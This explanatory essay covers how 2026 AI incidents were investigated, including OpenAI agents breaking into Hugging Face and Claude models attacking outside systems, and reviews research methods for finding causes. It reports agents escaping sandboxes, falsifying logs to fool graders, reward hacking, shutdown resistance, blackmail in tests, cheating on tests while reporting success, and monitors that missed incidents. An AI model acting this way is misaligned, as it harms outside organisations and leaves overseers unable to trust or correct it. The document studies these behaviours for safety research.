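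Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board the agents were then using, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents got onto the internet through a different weakness. As with the Comet's return to service in March 1954, the fixes had covered only the faults that people had identified.

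### What the outside investigators could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked there for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis is 91 pages long, while OpenAI's is 37.

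OpenAI gave the investigators more access as they asked for it. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. With the extra time and data, they discovered on that visit that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent organising the others.

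Nobody could have read all of this in the time available. Many of the transcripts were longer than a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), or about 750,000 words. Even if each had been only that long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. They caught the model missing a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this. OpenAI provided the computing for the work, worth about $400,000, for free, but METR took no payment.

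The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of them. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments, but a good enough falsification might leave no trace. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts at tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately saw. Both accounts can be true only if they concern different logs or different kinds of tampering.

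The two reports also give different accounts of the agents' goal. OpenAI wrote that they had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and wrongly expected the scorer to check their methods. METR's account explains more of the behaviour, including the effort agents put into falsifying records. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them.

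In its agreement with the investigators, OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover and kept the right to remove any non-public information from what they published. It allowed them to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. METR praised OpenAI's openness, but acknowledged that its judgments during drafting had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

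This was a real check, within limits. The investigators corrected their account as they got more data, and reached a different view of the motive from the company's. But the agreement excluded the training that had produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes. The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and said was closed even to its own researchers. These restrictions were a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but they prevented the investigators from testing their explanations on the model they most suspected.

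### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In one, a model called Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

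The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told so in its instructions. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had usually described the real internet as part of a simulation in their reasoning.

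A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote in a fuller assessment that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude "said it believed". When it showed outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

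In July the company had noted that its newest model stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was real, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers later reran that model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most cases, so the original result may have been luck.

The first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR's planned outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

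Anthropic did more than the other companies to try to reproduce what had happened. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

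METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. These terms are much broader than those it had at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had pressed Anthropic for evidence beyond transcripts because Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion and then found reasons to set it aside. The later experiments partly meet that request, but Anthropic designed and ran them itself.

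### Whether there was a shared cause

By early October 2026, nobody had established a cause common to these cases. The companies had named different causes and tested them in different ways:

| Case | Cause the company named | Main test of it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Several training changes combined | Return to the earlier version | Public comment only |
| Grok, 2025 | Instructions added by old code | xAI's unpublished experiments | Public comment only |
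| Hugging Face, 2026 | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, with cheating reinforced in training | Review of training records, and trials with customer safeguards | METR and Redwood, on behaviour but not training |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Open internet connection, biased reasoning and recklessness | Reruns and simulations | METR investigation agreed |

The best candidate for a link between the 2026 cases is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed this kind of cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. The model had misbehaved less before this training. Like the Farnborough tank test, the experiment showed that a suspected cause could produce the failure, but not that it had done so in the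 real incidents.

Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to its own incidents. But when it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause, and the behaviour had not become more common during training. This is evidence against a simple shared explanation, though reward hacking might still have caused the recklessness.

OpenAI's agents worked together and broke through barriers, while each Claude model acted alone and used a connection that people had left open. But all the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some of the models in both companies' tests could not reach their goal in the intended way. A broader explanation, that training rewarded something the company did not want, could also cover GPT-4o, but it gives an engineer little to fix.

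### Pauses and restarts

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 18 August, it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

That restart came two days after the technical report. OpenAI was in a better position than BOAC had been in March 1954, because it had an explanation and had tightened its controls. But the outside investigators had not examined the training or the fixes. One of the main fixes was having other models monitor agents' reasoning, which OpenAI said would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's tests give some reason for caution, because its own new monitors of that kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.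 The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. It is not clear whether this was the run that had restarted in August. By 25 September, OpenAI had said that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press (2026) linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer, when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It can judge for itself whether it has met that condition, and it does not have to establish a cause first.

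In April, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, but some tasks were still waiting for human review.

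### Who can compel evidence

METR got into both companies by invitation. Most of the new law on AI incidents requires companies to report what happened, which is different from letting someone else find out why:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
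| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company that refuses. The Act covers models that the public can use, but it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It may therefore not cover the internal model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

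California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade control, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies is debatable. The agents falsified records, but OpenAI thought they were trying to deceive automated graders and found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

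*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information is usually not enough to explain what an agent did. It recommends that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the agent's tools, and give these records to investigators on request. Investigators could then look for causes in the system itself, in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) or in the agent's handling of the task (such as misunderstanding a request).

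Some people want a permanent investigation body for AI like the NTSB, which can demand evidence and whose reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The United States set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

Transcripts contain trade secrets and methods of attack, which is a reason to limit what investigators publish but a poor reason to keep them out, since METR read unredacted transcripts under such limits. Speed is a bigger problem. The NTSB hopes to finish its Louisville report 18 months after the crash, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. Preliminary findings would help, as they do in aviation.

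The objection that seems hardest to answer is that companies might search less carefully or keep fewer records if every discovery brought in government investigators. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by searching old records, and the two affected organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed them. A duty to keep records would reduce that risk, as would legal protection like that Australia gave cockpit recordings. The duty would have to cover the model as well as its transcripts, and investigators would need a secure way to run the model.

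## What it takes to establish the cause of misbehaviour in an AI model

An investigator with enough access can rerun an AI model from just before it misbehaved, change one detail at a time, alter the model's internal activity, and retrain it without the suspect data. Researchers tried all four methods in 2025 and 2026. The experiments are good at finding what in a situation triggered the behaviour, but less good at explaining why the model was prone to it. Much of the best evidence also comes from small or open models, not from the models behind the 2026 break-ins.

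The cause matters because it determines the fix. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, the company can block destructive commands until a person approves them. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way round the block. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives this example and lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list does not show how often alarm is unjustified.

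### Rerunning the model from the record

To start, an investigator needs the checkpoint that misbehaved (a saved copy of the model's parameters), the full record of messages, and a snapshot of the files the model was working on. With these, the investigator can restart the model from any point in the record. The model will not do the same thing every time, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Investigators therefore rerun it many times and measure how often the behaviour returns.

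*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used reruns to find out why models blackmail someone in a fictional test. In the test, a model facing deletion learns of a man's affair and sometimes threatens to expose him. Its chain of thought often includes sentences about the importance of its survival, so self-preservation is the obvious candidate for the cause.

For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue from there 100 times, so a chain of 50 sentences would need 5,000 continuations. The models often wrote the removed idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until it did not reappear.

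Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcomes. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions of outcomes are identical, and got about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes at even odds, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers concluded that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalisation.

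Another of their experiments is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The hint had gradually influenced the reasoning without appearing in it. A concern for survival might influence reasoning in the same way, so the blackmail experiment is stronger evidence that the sentences about survival didn't cause the blackmail than that the concern itself didn't.

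Investigators can also miss a real cause by editing a model's reasoning clumsily. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written to discourage blackmail, the models mostly behaved as before. Sentences with a similar meaning that the models had generated themselves, at that point in their own reasoning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

### Changing one thing at a time

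Reruns are more informative when the investigator changes the situation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied a test where models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The model works through a series of maths problems, and partway through it is told that asking for the next one will shut it down. Allowing the shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task.

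The researchers varied the instructions and counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, asked for the next problem straight away:

| Situation | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
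| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the maths is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was confused about which instruction came first, and that this explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. The step from 84 to 100 per cent is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they also told the model to keep asking for problems. They added this instruction after noticing that the model sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. The last row is more persuasive, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the maths as before it.

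Palisade Research, which had first reported the behaviour, also found that wording affected it, but its clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

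AI agents can now run such experiments cheaply. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find its cause. In one case, a model called Gemma said that a short piece of code for picking a random number would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had misled the model. A complete investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

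Most serious misbehaviour will probably not have such a simple cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added an unrequested warning to the email. Removing the ethical content from the files cut this to 35 per cent. No other single change had more than about a third of that effect, and the rate fell to around 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several suspected motives together.

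Some causes had a visible effect only after others had been removed. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several stronger influences. An investigator who tested each factor alone would have wrongly ruled that one out. The recipient also made a difference, with the model giving the warning in 88 per cent of runs when the email went to the company's board, 23 per cent when it went to a regulator and 11 per cent when it went to landlords. Ethics alone can't easily explain that pattern.

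The number of runs needed to test every combination of possible causes grows quickly. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 features of the environment that might lead models to act without permission. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and running each one 30 times would take almost 123,000 runs. The paper instead used a statistical model to estimate the size of each effect. It also guarded against circular analysis, in which researchers select a case because it looks striking and then use the same data to measure how striking it is.

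### How many clean runs are enough

Thirty runs were plenty for Gemma's coding error, which appeared nearly nine times out of ten. A rare failure needs far more. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean result would be surprising, and the investigator can reject that value of *p* with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *p*:

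p ≈ 3 / n

This is often called the rule of three. It puts these limits on the true failure rate:

| Runs with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The 1,000 clean runs with Gemini are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind also had 500 clean runs each from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 per cent. These results are easily enough to show that the clearer instructions made a large difference. But if an agent met the same situation a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 daily failures.

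The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If a model failed once in 20,000 runs before the fix, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure even if the fix did nothing. Showing that the rate is now below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the investigator needs about 95,000 runs in total with no further failures.

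An investigator can often run a model 60,000 times. At five minutes per run, a thousand copies of the model would finish in five hours. The Farnborough tank, at five minutes per cycle, would have needed about seven months to complete 60,000 cycles, and no Comet cabin would have lasted that long. Long tasks can be expensive, though. At the price Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus, $25 per million output tokens, 60,000 runs that each produce a million tokens would cost $1.5 million.

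One shortcut is to exaggerate what a training run changed. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* compares the scores from before and after training and pushes them further in the same direction:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

If training raised a token's score from 1 to 3 and α is 2, the amplified score is 7. Behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then appear within far fewer samples. Amplification is a good way to find a failure, but it can't measure the real failure rate, because the amplified model is not the one people use.

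The rule also covers only the situations the investigator tested, so sixty thousand clean runs from a single prompt provide very little evidence of how the model will behave on another.

### Altering the model's internal activity

Changing the prompt can identify a trigger without explaining why the model reacts to it. To find out why, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that when they trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One of their models, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

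The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after the bad training and, out of 2.1 million features, kept 1,000 of those whose activity had risen most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model would start to misbehave.

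Ten features stood out. Adding one of them made the healthy model misbehave, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave better. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is easier to produce in the voice of a bad character, so training on it strengthens that voice, which then affects everything else the model writes.

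This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers could turn the behaviour up and down. Still, any large push to the activations might disturb the model. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by comparing its intervention with random ones of the same size. It also identifies the relevant direction in the activations before any bad training took place, so the direction is not simply a description of a model that had already gone wrong.

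The feature could also serve as an early warning, because it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad. The model did not visibly misbehave until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Finding the feature was easier than it would be after a real incident. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what behaviour to look for, that it was easy to reproduce and that it followed brief, narrow training. Even then, researchers have to sort carefully through the features that change most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in several models. Most had no obvious connection to misalignment, though features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had consistently risen and features for refusing requests had fallen.

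In a harder test of tools that only read activations, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to any of three such tools did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools usually detected both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly identified the detail as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed it.

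The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model and challenged others to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. One likely reason the tools helped more in those tests is that narrow training to plant a behaviour leaves unusually clear traces. The negative result does not count against the persona experiment, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let their agent alter the activations. For now, reading a model's internals seems more useful for finding possible causes than for confirming one.

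### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to show that part of a model's training caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that part. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data and checkpoints. During one stage of training, OLMo 2 had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse, but only if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

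In that stage, the model had learned from 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The researchers calculated how the model's activations differed between its new harmful answers and its old refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched this pattern. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

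They went back to the checkpoint from before that stage and repeated the training with different data:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap which answer is marked as better | 78% |
| Remove answers written by the four worst of the 20 models that had produced the data | 84% |

This is strong but incomplete evidence that the data contributed. Removing 8 per cent of the data left more than a third of the behaviour in place, so either the ranking missed some of the cause or something else also contributed. Swapping the labels also made the model slightly worse at maths.

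Outsiders can rarely do such an experiment. The full paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), notes that causal checks on other models will not be possible until their developers release the data and checkpoints.

A company can do it, but perhaps not in time. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company traced a harmless oddity, ChatGPT's growing fondness for mentioning goblins, to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. The signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins this many times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

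(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than the previous model because the habit had spread through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool as a workaround. Goblin mentions fell after March because the personality was retired, so the fall can't confirm that the reward signal was the origin. A proper check would require a model trained entirely after the change.

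### Tests the model may recognise

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way under investigation as it did in the original incident. That assumption is safe for aluminium, but a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. In the shutdown experiment with the advance warning, Gemini failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of runs. In 89 per cent of those failures, its chain of thought included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Some of the apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle.

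Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices its surroundings look artificial from one that also works out what the researchers are measuring and adjusts its behaviour to suit. Only a model that knows what the test is for can deliberately game it. In their email experiment, the model behaved much the same whether or not it mentioned a test. This is reassuring, but the comparison relies on the model writing down its suspicions.

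An artificial test can also mislead investigators even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that if a test contains conflicting instructions or nudges the model towards an action, investigators will often discover the flaw in the test and learn little about the model. Tests built to find failures are also a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use, and Anthropic gives this caution about its own tests.

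Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares the two. Kimi K3 never chose to take a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. By the rule of three, this puts its rate of choosing one below about 1.5 per cent, but that bound applies only to its answers to such dilemmas. In real coding tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions, it cheated in 83 of 120 runs, or 69 per cent. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in the dilemmas and cheated in all 120 coding runs.

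The two models also cheated differently. Gemini never mentioned the contradiction and in one case reported that all the tests had passed. Kimi explained the problem in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked the team to correct the test. Counting only how often each model cheated would miss this difference, which matters a great deal in deciding how worried to be.

A model's account of its past actions can depend on how the investigator asks. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why did my model do that?* pointed to an experiment in which an earlier Kimi model had read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about it as a continuation of the same conversation, but never when shown the same record as somebody else's work. The commenter thought this was more than lying or rationalising, because the model might have no fixed opinion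 to uncover.

### How far the comparison with the Comet goes

An investigator with the right checkpoint has a large advantage over the RAE, because a copy of a model is identical to the one that misbehaved. The RAE's tank test used a different aircraft, which is why Walter Tye could ask whether its life was typical of the fleet. The RAE also could not repeat the Elba aircraft's last flight from Rome. If the records are complete, investigators can return a model to the moment before the failure and see what happens, as often as their budget allows.

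The advantage is smaller if the original events involved live websites or other agents. Investigators then have to simulate the outside world, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using language models to do it. This may be the only practical option, but each simulated reply gives the model under investigation another chance to notice that something is wrong.

Models also leave nothing quite like the fatigue marks at the bolt hole. The process that broke the cabin made those marks directly, and they existed whether or not anyone had thought of fatigue. A chain of thought is easier to read than broken metal, but it may omit what influenced the model, as the professor's hint showed. Activations are harder for a model to misreport, but nobody can yet reliably read causes from them.

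Misbehaviour may also have no single origin. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training could help predict how badly it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The bad data triggered the change, but the result also depended on what the model had learned earlier. Alfred Murphy similarly blamed the general level of stress in the Comet instead of one hole. But de Havilland could measure stress and knew how to lower it, while AI companies have no comparable measure of how prone a model is to misbehave.

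### Whether a fix needs the origin

Knowing the trigger is enough for many purposes. A company that wants Gemini to accept a shutdown during a set of maths problems can tell it clearly that shutdown comes first, without knowing which part of training made it so strongly inclined to finish the task. Similarly, an airline could replace a faulty window without understanding metal fatigue.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the fix may not work in a new situation. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown is only one of many unwanted steps that would help a model reach almost any goal, and developers can write instructions only against the ones they think of. In the commenter's view, the experiment showed only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to reasoning about what would help them reach a goal. More training on long tasks might change that.

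One of the researchers replied that the model's attempt to finish its assigned task fully explained the results. The results did not rule out a more general tendency towards self-preservation, but he no longer thought the test was evidence for one. The commenter answered that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already doing the kind of reasoning that worried him.

Both accept that the model resisted because shutdown would stop it from finishing. They disagree about how far that reasoning will spread, which the experiment did not test. The objection seems stronger for an agent that works in many different settings than for a model with one narrow job, because nobody can list all the instructions the agent will need.

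One way to make progress is to test whether an explanation predicts something new. *Model Incrimination* takes roughly this approach to six kinds of troubling behaviour. Since nobody knows the true cause, it looks for agreement between independent experiments. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code stopped it from saving its work. In 13 per cent of runs, it disobeyed its instructions by getting round the check instead of fixing the errors.

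The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding effort. If so, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also asked the model about the task as an outsider. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have said that the errors did not need fixing, but it never did. An explanation that passes such tests is more useful than a list of triggers because it helps developers predict where else the model might take shortcuts.

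The researchers had less success in finding out whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model trying to hide the shortcut would choose a narrow review more often after taking it. The model did not do this, but the researchers could not tell why. It may have seen nothing wrong with what it had done, recognised the test, or failed to understand the choice.
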